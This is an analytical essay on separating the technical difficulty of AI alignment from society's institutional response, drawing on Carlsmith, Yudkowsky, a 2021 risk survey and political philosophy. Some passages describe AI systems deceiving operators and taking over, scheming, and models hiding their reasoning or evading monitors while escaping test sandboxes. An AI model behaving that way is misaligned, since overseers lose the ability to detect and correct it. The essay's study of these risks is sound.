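Yudkowsky describes a related error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. The forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. After Trump passed four, this method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. Passing the early stages was evidence that Trump would pass the later ones, so the probability for each stage should have been conditional on his passing the earlier ones.

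Bentham's Bulldog knows about this fallacy and says that his probabilities are conditional. He lists five things that could prevent disaster:

- a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them;
- a 70% chance that better methods do;
- a 60% chance that people notice the danger and shut the systems down;
- a 20% chance that the AI cannot defeat humanity.

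The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Harms objects that some of the evidence is still counted twice. For example, reinforcement learning is one of the reasons given for expecting better methods to succeed, although that stage of the estimate already assumes this kind of training has failed.

The same problem with institutions arises at the shutdown stage. By then, researchers have failed to find a solution in time or developers have failed to use one. If haste caused the failure, it also makes a worldwide shutdown less likely, while a problem that takes very long to solve requires a longer shutdown. If these considerations raise the chance that a shutdown fails from 40% to 60%, the total risk rises from 2.6% to 3.9%.

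Harms would use only two stages: whether people build superintelligence and, if they do, whether the outcome is fine. This leaves less room for double counting. But Carlsmith notes that merging many steps into a few can hide how many separate things have to happen.

### Definition, correlation and cause

In the four-case example, the definition of "in time" is the only link between failure and institutions. In practice, difficulty and institutions may also be correlated. Fast AI progress, for instance, might leave society less time and also produce stranger systems that take longer to align. Problems that need many years would then tend to arise when less time is available.

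Suppose each value still has a 50% chance, but the values are now correlated. There is a 40% chance that alignment needs 15 years and society provides three, a 40% chance that it needs five and society provides ten, and a 10% chance of each other combination. The probability of failure falls to 60%, even though long problems now tend to come with short periods. Researchers succeed only when alignment needs five years and society provides ten, and this correlation makes that combination more likely. If long problems instead tend to come with long periods, the successful combination has only a 10% chance and the probability of failure rises to 90%.

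The effect reverses if society provides 7 or 20 years. Researchers then fail only when a 15-year problem meets a seven-year period.

| Years provided | No correlation | Long problems tend to get short periods | Long problems tend to get long periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 10 | 75% | 60% | 90% |
| 7 or 20 | 25% | 40% | 10% |

A correlation between difficulty and institutions can therefore raise or lower the risk. A forecaster cannot tell which without estimating how many years it would take to solve alignment and how many years institutions would provide.

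Causal influence matters most to people who want to change the outcome. In the case where fast progress explains the correlation, suppose a treaty guarantees ten years and has no effect on the problem itself. The chance of failure falls from 60% to 50%. But if the treaty also stops researchers from studying stronger models, a problem that would have taken five years might take 12. Researchers would then fail in every case despite the extra time.

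Difficulty can also influence institutions. Carlsmith expects visible failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that well-known nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. A problem that looks hard early on might therefore get more time than an easier one that looks harmless. This response could fail if AI capabilities grow too fast for institutions to react, or if misaligned systems behave well until it is too late to correct them.

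Better wording can remove the dependence that comes from the definition, because a forecaster can estimate the years needed and the years available separately before comparing them. The two may still be correlated, or one may influence the other.

### The 2021 survey

Even careful wording can leave technical and institutional causes mixed together. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, most of them at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or two university research centres. He reported the 44 replies in *Existential risk from AI survey results*.

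Both questions asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In one, the cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and in the other it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

Bensinger explained the research question by comparing our world with one that is as similar as possible, except that people make a huge research effort. For example, ten thousand top researchers, copied into computers, might work together for 200 years of their own time, or two million person-years in total, well before anyone builds AGI. He ruled out a comparison with a world in which God hands over the perfect program. The research question is thus relative to research effort, and unusually, it specifies how much effort the alternative world involves.

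The median answer was 20% for too little research and 30% for AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted. The means were about 30% and 40%. Individual answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% on the first and 96% on the second.

One catastrophe can fall under both questions. Suppose a company spends three years on a problem that needs five, then deploys a system that deceives its operators and takes over. The system did not do what the company wanted, and more research would have prevented the disaster. The medians therefore can't be added to get a total risk of 50%. Of the 43 people who gave a single figure for each question, 12 had answers that add up to more than 100%, which makes sense only if the outcomes overlap. For the person who answered 98% and 96%, the probability that both apply must be at least 94%.

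Twenty-nine people gave a higher probability to AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted than to too little research, five did the reverse, and nine gave both the same probability. One MIRI respondent, who answered 26% for research and 66% for deployers' intentions, explained the gap by saying that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that those who use it might lose out to competitors, or that alignment might be impossible. The first two reasons are institutional and the third is technical, so the gap does not measure either kind of difficulty on its own.

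Another respondent, who gave 10% for research and 5% for deployers' intentions, thought that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures. In that case, a war between countries could count as the result of too little safety research even if every AI system did what its deployers wanted.

Bensinger had asked people to imagine more research with nothing else about the world changed, but some respondents also seem to have found it hard to do this without imagining better institutions. One OpenAI researcher answered 15% for research, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand a blueprint to developers who might ignore it. The answer would double to about 30% if the researchers built the AGI themselves, because the alternative world would then be much safer and more of our own risk would count as the result of too little research. Another respondent thought that a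 civilization willing to pause for such an effort would already have the slack to remove most of the risk.

The survey is a weak guide to the size of the risk. Only 38% of those invited replied, many said their answers were unstable, and respondents disagreed about what the questions meant. Bensinger would count losing 10% of the galaxies we could reach as a catastrophe, while some readers thought "drastically less" meant losing most of the future's value. The comments are better evidence about the wording of the questions, because they show that specialists had to make assumptions about institutions before answering a question about research.

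### What society cannot do and what it will not do

Anyone who separates the two premises has to decide which institutions to take for granted. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky took weak coordination for granted. That might be justified if people are unable to coordinate better, but they may only be unwilling to.

In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), the philosopher David Estlund considers whether a theory of justice can be true if no society will ever live up to it. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, but denies that people escape a duty because they will not do it. He proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he illustrates the difference by saying that he could easily dance like a chicken during a lecture but will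 not.

Estlund also imagines a man, Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Bill can dispose of it properly, because he would succeed if he tried, so his selfishness does not excuse him. The same would be true of everyone else in the world if they all made Bill's excuse. Estlund concludes that selfishness does not cancel a duty even if it is part of human nature.

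The distinction changes how the failures in the four-case example divide. Suppose society could provide ten years if it tried, but has a 50% chance of providing only three. Half the time, alignment needs 15 years, and researchers fail even if society does its best. In another quarter of cases, alignment needs five years and society provides only three because it is unwilling to provide more. Society could therefore prevent only 25 of the 75 percentage points of failure. If it could provide 20 years but still provided only three or ten, every failure in the table would be preventable, and the whole 75% would be due to society's unwillingness to provide more time.

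A forecaster can ignore this distinction when predicting whether researchers will run out of time, because a treaty that governments could sign but never will gives researchers no extra years. Estlund agrees that practical proposals have to allow for how people will behave. He borrows the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it, but would never write it. Perhaps he should therefore decline, even though he still has a duty to accept and write the review. Similarly, humanity might have a duty to pause AI development for decades, while a researcher who knows that it won't should plan for three years. Yudkowsky can reasonably take weak coordination as given when choosing research, but institutions may still be to blame if that research fails.

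David Wiens disputes Estlund's account in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice*. He argues that a lack of motivation can limit what justice demands of a person who makes a good-faith effort to overcome it. More generally, he thinks justice demands only what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. Estlund (2015) defends his position in *Reply to Wiens*. Nicholas Southwood also thinks Estlund's argument fails, but he thinks its failure suggests another way to resist excuses based on human nature. On Wiens's view, no one could demand a treaty that was sufficiently improbable, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. Two people who disagreed about how improbable is too improbable would still disagree about whether the same failure was technical.

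Groups complicate the matter further. In another of Estlund's examples, a patient will die unless Dr Slice operates and Dr Patch stitches the wound, but each will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice should not cut a patient whom nobody will stitch, and without a cut Patch has nothing to stitch. Each seems to act correctly given what the other will do, yet the patient dies. Estlund concludes that morality can require something of the pair even when neither doctor breaks an individual duty.

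AI companies may be in a similar position. If one company slows down and its rivals do not, it may gain no time for anyone, but if they all slowed down together, they could gain years. A company deciding what to do alone has to take its rivals' behaviour as given, but someone asking what humanity could do does not have to, because the rivals are part of humanity.

Even a group whose members all want to cooperate may lack the tools to do so, as AI company employees warned in their July 2026 statement. If governments cannot check whether a rival has stopped training a dangerous system, they might try hard to keep an agreement and still fail. By Estlund's test, that looks more like inability than unwillingness. Part of the failure to coordinate would then be a technical problem, and engineers who found a reliable way to check might extend the time available from three years to ten without making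 alignment any easier.

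## Separating the problem from society's response to it

Forecasters count the effect of institutions twice when one phrase, such as "too hard to solve in time", covers both the problem and society's response to it. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes the two separately. Separating them prevents the double counting, but it doesn't settle how much of a failure to blame on institutions. Society also has more influence over the problem than the division suggests.

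### Problem profiles and competence profiles

A problem profile consists of the technical facts that determine how hard alignment is. Carlsmith says the profile is "set by Nature", so we don't control these facts, though we are uncertain about them. They include which kinds of training make models scheme by default, which errors in the training signal cause which kinds of misalignment, and how much less competitive a developer becomes by keeping an AI agent's reasoning readable.

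A competence profile is the range of problem profiles on which a civilization would avoid failure. Carlsmith calls it much more "up to us" than the problem profile, though he adds that any particular "we" has limited control over it. A civilization can avoid failure by keeping control of AI, whether it gains the main benefits of superintelligence or gives up some of them, for instance by never building superintelligent agents. It could therefore avoid failure even if it can't solve the problem.

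Carlsmith states the formula in words. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that profile *i* is the real one, and *cᵢ* the probability that our civilization avoids failure if it is. Then

*P*(avoiding failure) = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + … + *pₙcₙ*.

The calculation with Martin's ten levels had the same form, but a profile contains much more than the name of a sufficient technique. For simplicity, Carlsmith sometimes places profiles on a single scale of hardness. In harder profiles, problems such as deception and opacity appear more consistently, occur in a wider range of systems, and take more effort and resources to fix. Hardness in this sense depends partly on the effort and resources needed, but not on how much of them society provides.

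The definition isn't circular, even though competence consists of the problems a civilization would survive. Those problems can be specified without knowing which one the civilization will face, just as engineers can state which loads a bridge would carry without knowing which lorries will cross it. Unlike loads, which can be ranked by weight, alignment problems have no such ranking. Suppose there are three possible problem profiles and two societies, one patient and one large.

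| Problem profile | Probability | Patient society | Large society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | Survives | Survives |
| Needs decades of theory | 30% | Survives | Fails |
| Needs hundreds of thousands of people | 20% | Fails | Survives |
| Chance of avoiding failure | | 80% | 70% |

The patient society seems more competent, but if the 30% and the 20% were swapped, the large society would have the better chance, even though neither society had changed. A forecaster who gives civilization a single score for competence is therefore already guessing about the technical problem. Premises about technology and premises about institutions can each contain hidden assumptions about the other.

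Some people who judge AI companies state the second kind of assumption openly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who believes the problems are difficult but within the range its approaches can solve, and that things look "rather grim for everyone" to someone who believes the problems are well beyond that range. These two people could agree about everything Anthropic does and still judge it differently.

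### The three security factors

Carlsmith divides competence into three abilities, which he calls security factors:

- Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. It includes research on controlling what AI systems want and measures that limit what they can do.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a development would be. It includes tests for dangerous behaviour and the scientific understanding needed to interpret them.
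- Capability restraint is the ability to slow or redirect development when safety requires it. It includes caution by single companies as well as treaties and regulation.

He uses two quantities to explain how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build safely. The developer has to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier and the edge of the range are, and restraint stops the frontier from crossing the edge.

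Carlsmith compares developing AI safely to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that can melt the slime safely (safety progress), a weak torch to find it with (risk evaluation), and the ability to stand still until it is gone (restraint). A better lamp helps little if the explorers can't see the slime or won't wait for it to melt. If several groups are in the cave, one careless group can release enough gas to kill them all.

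The factors also depend on what Carlsmith calls backdrop capacity, meaning how well a civilization functions in general, including its wealth, education and quality of government.

The safety range doesn't measure competence alone, however, because it also depends on how hard the problem is. Carlsmith notes that someone who thinks the problem is easy might place the edge of the range very high, and someone who thinks AI is safe by default might not draw an edge at all. If a company can safely build a very capable system, the reason may be ten years of excellent research, or it may be that the problem never needed much. To tell which, a forecaster has to look at what people put into the research as well as the results.

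### The response curve with several inputs

A response curve relates the probability of solving alignment to the inputs society provides. The earlier curve covered only labour, measured in person-years, but a more general one covers every combination *x* of inputs. One such combination is ten years, 1,000 researchers, $10 billion, full access to the models and one critical try.

Each problem profile *i* has its own curve *fᵢ*(*x*). Let *q*(*x* | *i*) be the probability that society provides the combination *x* if profile *i* is the real one. Then

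*P*(solving alignment) = Σ*ᵢ* *pᵢ* × Σ*ₓ* *q*(*x* | *i*) × *fᵢ*(*x*).

The probabilities *pᵢ* and the shapes of the curves *fᵢ* are technical claims, and the probabilities *q* are institutional ones. The inner sum corresponds to Carlsmith's *cᵢ*, except that it leaves out civilizations that survive without solving alignment. If society would provide the same inputs whatever the profile, a forecaster can average the curves into one, *f*(*x*), and use only that. But the forecaster has to keep the curves separate if some profiles cause early accidents that lead governments to allow more time.

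The forecaster also has to specify how well people use the inputs. A thousand researchers in rival companies that hide their results from one another will probably achieve less than a thousand who share them. A forecaster who draws a lower curve because of this secrecy is describing institutions as well as the problem. The forecaster can avoid this by assuming a fixed standard, such as work organized as openly as academic physics, and counting any shortfall as a smaller input.

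A worked curve needs only one input that varies. Suppose 1,000 researchers have full access and one critical try, and Dana, a forecaster, wants to know how the chance of success depends on the number of years, *t*. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a solution exists. If it does, she thinks researchers are equally likely to find it in any year in which they are still looking, and that they will need ten years on average. The chance that they are still looking after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/10), so

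*f*(*t*) = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)).

This gives a 16% chance of success in two years and a 78% chance in 20. If Dana thinks society is equally likely to provide either amount of time, the overall chance is the average, 47%. Putting the average number of years, 11, into the formula would give 60%, which is too high because the curve flattens as time passes.

Suppose a treaty then guarantees 20 years. Dana's estimate of success rises from 47% to 78%, but she doesn't change the curve because she has learned nothing new about machines. A forecaster whose technical premise was "too hard to solve in time" would have to revise that premise.

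### Three wordings of the technical premise

Dana can express her technical view as the whole curve, as the chance of success at a fixed reference level of inputs, or as the inputs needed for a given chance of success. None of these depends on what society will provide. They differ in how much they leave out, which is easier to see with a second forecaster.

Eli thinks that researchers need eight years of groundwork during which nothing can succeed. After that, he expects them to need only another 2.2 years on average, and he gives a 95% chance that a solution exists. His curve is zero up to eight years and then

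*g*(*t*) = 0.95 × (1 − e^(−(*t* − 8)/2.2)).

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with 5 years | 35% | 0% |
| Chance of success with 10 years | 57% | 57% |
| Chance of success with 20 years | 78% | 95% |
| Years needed for a 50% chance | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Years needed for an 80% chance | 22 | 12.1 |
| Years needed for a 90% chance | No number is enough | 14.5 |

The most informative wording gives the whole curve, because anyone can combine Dana's formula with their own forecast of how much time society will allow, even if they disagree with hers. But the formula is simple only because she fixed everything except time. If she varied five inputs, with four possible levels of each, she would have to estimate 4⁵, or 1,024, probabilities.

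A reference level reduces this to one claim. Dana might say that 1,000 researchers with full access, one critical try and ten years have a 43% chance of failing. This is effort-relative difficulty with the effort specified, and whether it is true doesn't depend on what governments do. But Eli would make the same claim, even though the two disagree about the chance of failing with five years and with 20. A government choosing between five years and 20 would want to know about that disagreement.

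A reference level is more useful to a forecaster if it is plausible. Yudkowsky says that scientists could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, which is far more than society is likely to provide. His claim is clear, but it is little help in estimating the chance of success in ten years with one try.

Stating the inputs needed for a given chance of success helps people who have to decide how long to wait. Dana would tell them that an 80% chance takes 22 years, and Eli would say about 12. The numerator of the "alignment tax" ratio is stated this way, as the number of years until humanity is 95% confident that AGI is safe. But Dana can't give a number of years for 95%, because she thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is impossible. The answer also isn't a single number when there is more than one input, since 3,000 researchers might reach the same 80% sooner.

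Eli is more pessimistic than Dana about reaching a 50% chance of success but more optimistic about reaching 80%, so their order depends on the target. For most purposes, it would probably be enough to give the chance of success for two periods, such as the shortest and longest that seem plausible. Dana's "35% with five years and 78% with 20" distinguishes her forecast from Eli's and shows how much she thinks a delay would help.

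### Why separate claims do not divide the blame

After a disaster, people would want to know how much of it was due to the difficulty of alignment and how much to bad institutions. In general, even someone who knew the response curve and the inputs could not work this out.

Suppose alignment needs 15 years and society provides three, as in one row of the four-case example. Researchers would still fail if only the time provided rose to ten years, or if only the time needed fell to five. They would succeed if both changes happened.

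When success requires both an easier problem and more time, the cause that seems to explain failure depends on which change an analyst imagines first. If the problem is made easier first, the outcome is still failure until time is added, so the lack of time seems to explain everything. If time is added first, difficulty seems to explain everything. Averaging the two orders assigns half to each cause, but it would do so in every case where both changes are necessary, so the even split comes from the averaging rule rather than from any fact about alignment.

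The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), writing about attempts to divide human traits into a share due to genes and a share due to environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, we can compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

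Geneticists can still calculate how much of the variation in a population is associated with differences in genes. Lewontin argued that the result describes that population in its particular range of environments, and that it can change completely in another population even if every gene works in the same way. He contrasted it with the norm of reaction, which shows how an organism with given genes would develop in each environment. The equivalent for a problem profile is a response curve, which shows how the attempt to solve a given problem would turn out at each level of inputs.

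The four-case example can show the same effect. Let *e* be the probability that alignment needs only five years and *l* the probability that society provides ten, and suppose that the two are independent. Researchers succeed only if both are true. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the variance of the outcome is *el*(1 − *el*), which splits into three parts:

- *e*²*l*(1 − *l*), which goes along with the time provided;
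- *l*²*e*(1 − *e*), which goes along with the difficulty of the problem;
- *el*(1 − *e*)(1 − *l*), which belongs to the combination of the two.

| Chance that alignment needs only 5 years | Chance that society provides 10 years | Share due to time | Share due to difficulty | Share due to the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 82% | 9% |

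In the second row, almost every possible problem can be solved in ten years, so success depends mainly on whether society provides that much time. Society nearly always does in the third row, so success there depends mainly on how hard the problem is. The same combinations of time and difficulty lead to success in every row. Two historians who agreed about how alignment works could still give opposite accounts of what usually causes failure, because they imagined different ranges of what might have happened.

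Fixed shares would make sense if causes simply added up, like the bricks of the two men who work separately. An extra year would then raise the chance of success by the same amount for every problem, so the response curves for easy and hard problems would be parallel. But with no time and no researchers, the chance of success is zero for every problem, so all the curves start at the same point and can be parallel throughout only if they are identical.

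Society is to blame for a lack of time only if it could have provided enough. So even if nature can't be blamed for anything, it doesn't follow that all the blame belongs to institutions.

The argument also affects how people should choose policies. Carlsmith recommends improving civilization's competence at the margin, wherever extra effort does the most good. But when two changes are both necessary, each may look worthless on its own. If alignment requires 15 years and society provides three, extending the time to ten years would not be enough, and neither would reducing the requirement to five. Someone who tested the two proposals separately would reject both, although together they would succeed.

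### Whether nature sets the problem

The requirement could fall from 15 years to five even if nature sets the problem, because many of the facts that Carlsmith puts in the problem profile are conditional. Nature determines whether a certain kind of training makes models scheme, but developers decide whether to use it. Their choice may make the problem far easier, just as one route up a mountain may be far easier than another.

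Carlsmith discusses several other routes. Governments might forbid autonomous general agents and allow only AI that works more like a tool. Researchers might find a way to build AI whose internal workings are easier to understand. Or people might emulate human brains on computers. The emulations would start with human motivations, though Carlsmith warns that they might not be safe if they had the chance to take over. He also counts knowing which kinds of AI are more dangerous as part of risk evaluation, and this knowledge would be pointless if developers had no choice about which kind to build.

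Suppose that, with the same ten years and 1,000 researchers, the chance of success is 90% for tool-like AI and 57% for autonomous agents. A law that allowed only tool-like AI would raise the chance from 57% to 90% without more research time or any change in the laws of nature. Companies might not accept the law, however, if tool-like systems were not useful enough.

### How capable the system has to be

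Society also influences how powerful an AI system researchers have to align. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The reviewers, who work at METR, thought this was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

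The review is fairly weak evidence because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Still, their finding is a reason not to conclude from a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026 that alignment is easy. A poorly aligned system can be harmless if it is too weak to do much damage.

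The margin may be shrinking. Anthropic had previously called the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its argument that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anyone who asks whether we can align AI therefore has to specify which AI. Researchers might need two years to align a system about as capable as those of July 2026 and 20 years to align one that can outwit every human overseer.

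More capable systems can also be harder to study. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release, partly to find out whether monitors could catch them doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

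AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain them), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute thinks other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

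Because the testers told the models to escape, that experiment measures how well models can evade a monitor, not how often they would try. But it does suggest that the inputs to alignment research can become less useful. Researchers who can read all of a model's written reasoning learn less from it if the model does most of its thinking outside that text. Five years of research on today's models might therefore achieve more than five years on their successors, even with the same people, money and permissions.

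One of Carlsmith's technical facts is how much competitiveness a developer loses by keeping an agent's reasoning readable. Nature determines the size of that loss, but companies have some control over whether they accept it. A company facing strong competition may refuse, while a regulator could require every company to keep its agents' reasoning readable.

### How rivals change the task

Which system a developer has to align also depends on what its rivals are doing. If every group agreed to wait, the leader would not need an AGI powerful enough to stop the others, and could start with an assistant that only does alignment research.

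In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith uses an example to show how expectations can decide whether countries wait. Two countries can build superintelligence. If one rushes and builds it first, it faces a 50% chance of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the chance is 60%. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%.

Suppose a country gives a value of 0 to extinction, 1 to a surviving world that it leads, *v* to one that its rival leads, and *m* to one that the two lead together.

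- If the rival rushes, rushing first is worth 0.5 × 1, or 0.5, and waiting is worth 0.4*v*. Rushing is better for any country that would rather lead than follow, since *v* is then less than 1.
- If the rival waits, rushing is still worth 0.5, but waiting is worth 0.9*m*. Waiting is better if *m* is more than about 0.56.

Countries that meet both conditions will rush or wait depending on which they expect the others to do. Carlsmith compares this to the stag hunt in game theory, where hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate. He contrasts it with the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. He warns that a country whose leaders don't believe in the danger might rush anyway.

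In the example, the chance of extinction is 10% if both countries wait and at least 50% if one rushes ahead, even though the technical facts are the same in both cases. As with competing companies, each country takes its rival's behaviour as given, but for humanity as a whole that behaviour is part of the response.

### How much risk is acceptable

Society also decides what counts as success. Carlsmith acknowledges that safety is a matter of degree and says his model works for any standard, such as a maximum probability of failure. The standard greatly affects how hard the task looks. On Dana's curve, a society that would accept a 50% chance of failure has to wait about eight years, one that would accept only 20% has to wait 22, and one that would accept only 5% could never go ahead.

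Some people would accept very high risks. Yudkowsky, for example, would accept a risk of just under 50% for a pivotal task. Carlsmith would ask much more of private companies. He thinks their safety arguments should be at least as detailed as those governments now require for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should have to approve them.

A strict standard is hard to apply if nobody can measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that more capable AI systems would try to weaken or escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A society that required a risk below 1% might then have to wait for better measurements even if the system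 was already safe. The delay would be due partly to the standard and partly to how well risk can be measured.

### Writing the choices into the curve

A defender of Carlsmith's division can answer these objections well by making the system's design, *d*, and its level of capability, *k*, further inputs to the curve. The chance of success is then *f*(*x*, *d*, *k*), where *x* still stands for time, labour, money, access and retries. Society chooses the combination of inputs, and nature determines the chance of success for each combination. The acceptable risk, *r*, doesn't have to be an input, because it only determines which combinations are good enough, namely those for which *f*(*x*, *d*, *k*) is at least 1 − *r*.

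With this definition, the technical premise again makes no claim about what society will do. The same reply would work against any similar objection, because any choice that affects the outcome can be added as an input. Absolute difficulty would then be the whole function, which would not change when a treaty was signed or a company became careless.

But the function is much harder to estimate. Including four possible designs and four levels of capability raises the number of combinations from Dana's 1,024 to 16,384. Researchers have direct evidence about only a few of these combinations. The METR review and the AISI tests cover systems that companies have built, and nobody can run similar tests on designs that exist only as proposals.

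A forecaster might also learn little about the risk from a complete function. Suppose Dana knew for certain that the chance of failure was 10% for tool-like AI and 43% for autonomous agents, given the same research effort. She would know everything relevant about the technology, but her estimate of the risk could still be anywhere from 10% to 43%, depending on which kind of AI she expected companies to build. She also couldn't say how hard alignment was without knowing which kind of AI was meant.

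A practical compromise is to assume the design and capability that companies seem likely to build, and to state that assumption. Dana could say that 1,000 researchers with full access, ten years and one critical try would have a 57% chance of aligning autonomous agents that are trained by 2026 methods and can replace human AI researchers. A treaty that gave researchers ten more years wouldn't change that claim. A ban on autonomous agents wouldn't make it false, but forecasters would need a different claim about the systems that companies could still build.

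## What pessimists mean when they call alignment hard

Dana specifies a kind of system, a level of research effort and a chance of success. Pessimists rarely put all of this in one sentence. When they call alignment hard, the reader has to work out from the rest of the text which system they mean, what would count as success, how much research effort, time and coordination they assume, and how likely they think success is.

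### The standard in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for success in *AGI Ruin*. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", whatever method people used and even if the system doesn't share human values exactly. He considers even a significant chance that anyone survives a powerful AGI too difficult to achieve.

Yudkowsky also thinks the strictness of the standard hardly matters. He says anyone who could bring the chance of killing everybody below near certainty could probably bring it below 5% with slightly more effort. Dana would disagree, since on her curve a strict standard takes far longer to meet than a lenient one. Yudkowsky states his view only in passing and gives no figures for it.

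The system he has in mind is powerful enough for a "pivotal act", a single large task that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example, which he says he doesn't actually advocate, is to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A weaker system might be safe, he argues, but it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The technical claim therefore depends on a forecast about other developers. If they would all reliably stop, researchers could start with something much weaker. Yudkowsky replies that restraint by the powerful actors only delays the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software halts worldwide.

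He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, and he thinks there will be only one critical try at alignment. He also argues that more money would not help much. He writes that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise, because people in the field cannot tell real progress from apparent progress, and that paying famous geniuses $5 million each would not produce great alignment work either.

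The list gives a low chance of success on the present course and a good one with 100 years and unlimited retries, but it covers less of what lies in between. Yudkowsky expects many better-prepared worlds to die too, even though they started earlier and moved half of their future string theorists into alignment. He doesn't say how many, or what the chance would be with 30 years and one try, which is closer to what a treaty might provide.

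### Building with today's methods

The main claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, say much the same in their introduction, but with a date. They expect an unprecedented catastrophe if AI becomes smarter than humans this decade.

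The conditional specifies a level of knowledge instead of a number of years or researchers, so a treaty could not make it false. But it doesn't show that alignment is hard. A passenger jet built with the methods of 1910 would have crashed, yet airlines were flying jets by the 1950s. The conditional describes how far present methods fall short, so a pessimist still needs a reason to think better methods will take a long time.

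In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares look for such reasons in other kinds of engineering. Engineers can't repair most space probes after launch, a nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react, and attackers deliberately search for the rare cases in which a computer's security fails. They think alignment combines these problems. If they are right, alignment would need more preparation in any society, though the comparison doesn't show how much more.

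In its strategy update, MIRI (2024) considers it very unlikely that the alignment field can make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. The update also reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, in which the median forecast for AGI was nine years away and the mean was 14.6. With the median as the deadline, the claim is roughly that the field, as it was then, would very probably fail if it had about nine years.

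MIRI once placed more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, because the obstacles to a treaty were so obvious. It changed its mind because it lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public were more receptive than it had expected. It now wants governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand the problem far better. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) predicts that unless governments act together to halt work on the most advanced AI, humanity will very probably face a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

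In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky took weak coordination as given and called the remaining problem technical. Three years later, the institute he co-founded was trying to improve coordination between governments. Someone whose opinion of the machines hadn't changed could reasonably have stopped calling the problem technical, because a form of coordination no longer seemed implausible.

### Smarter researchers

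A footnote to the strategy update adds that Soares and Yudkowsky believe humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They would first enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. Others at MIRI vary in how much hope they have for alignment research by unenhanced humans.

This makes the quality of researchers a separate input. Counting person-years treats researchers as interchangeable, but if a necessary step is beyond everyone alive, adding more people of the same ability does not help. Ten enhanced people might complete in five years a step that 10,000 ordinary researchers could not complete in fifty.

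The footnote can be read as consistent with *AGI Ruin*, which allows that "merely human" science could solve alignment in 100 years, because that estimate assumed unlimited retries. Researchers can learn from repeated failures if those failures do no lasting harm, but with a single critical try they have to notice their mistakes beforehand. Yudkowsky hopes enhanced people would stop expecting success from ideas that later fail. On this reading, their better judgement would substitute for retries.

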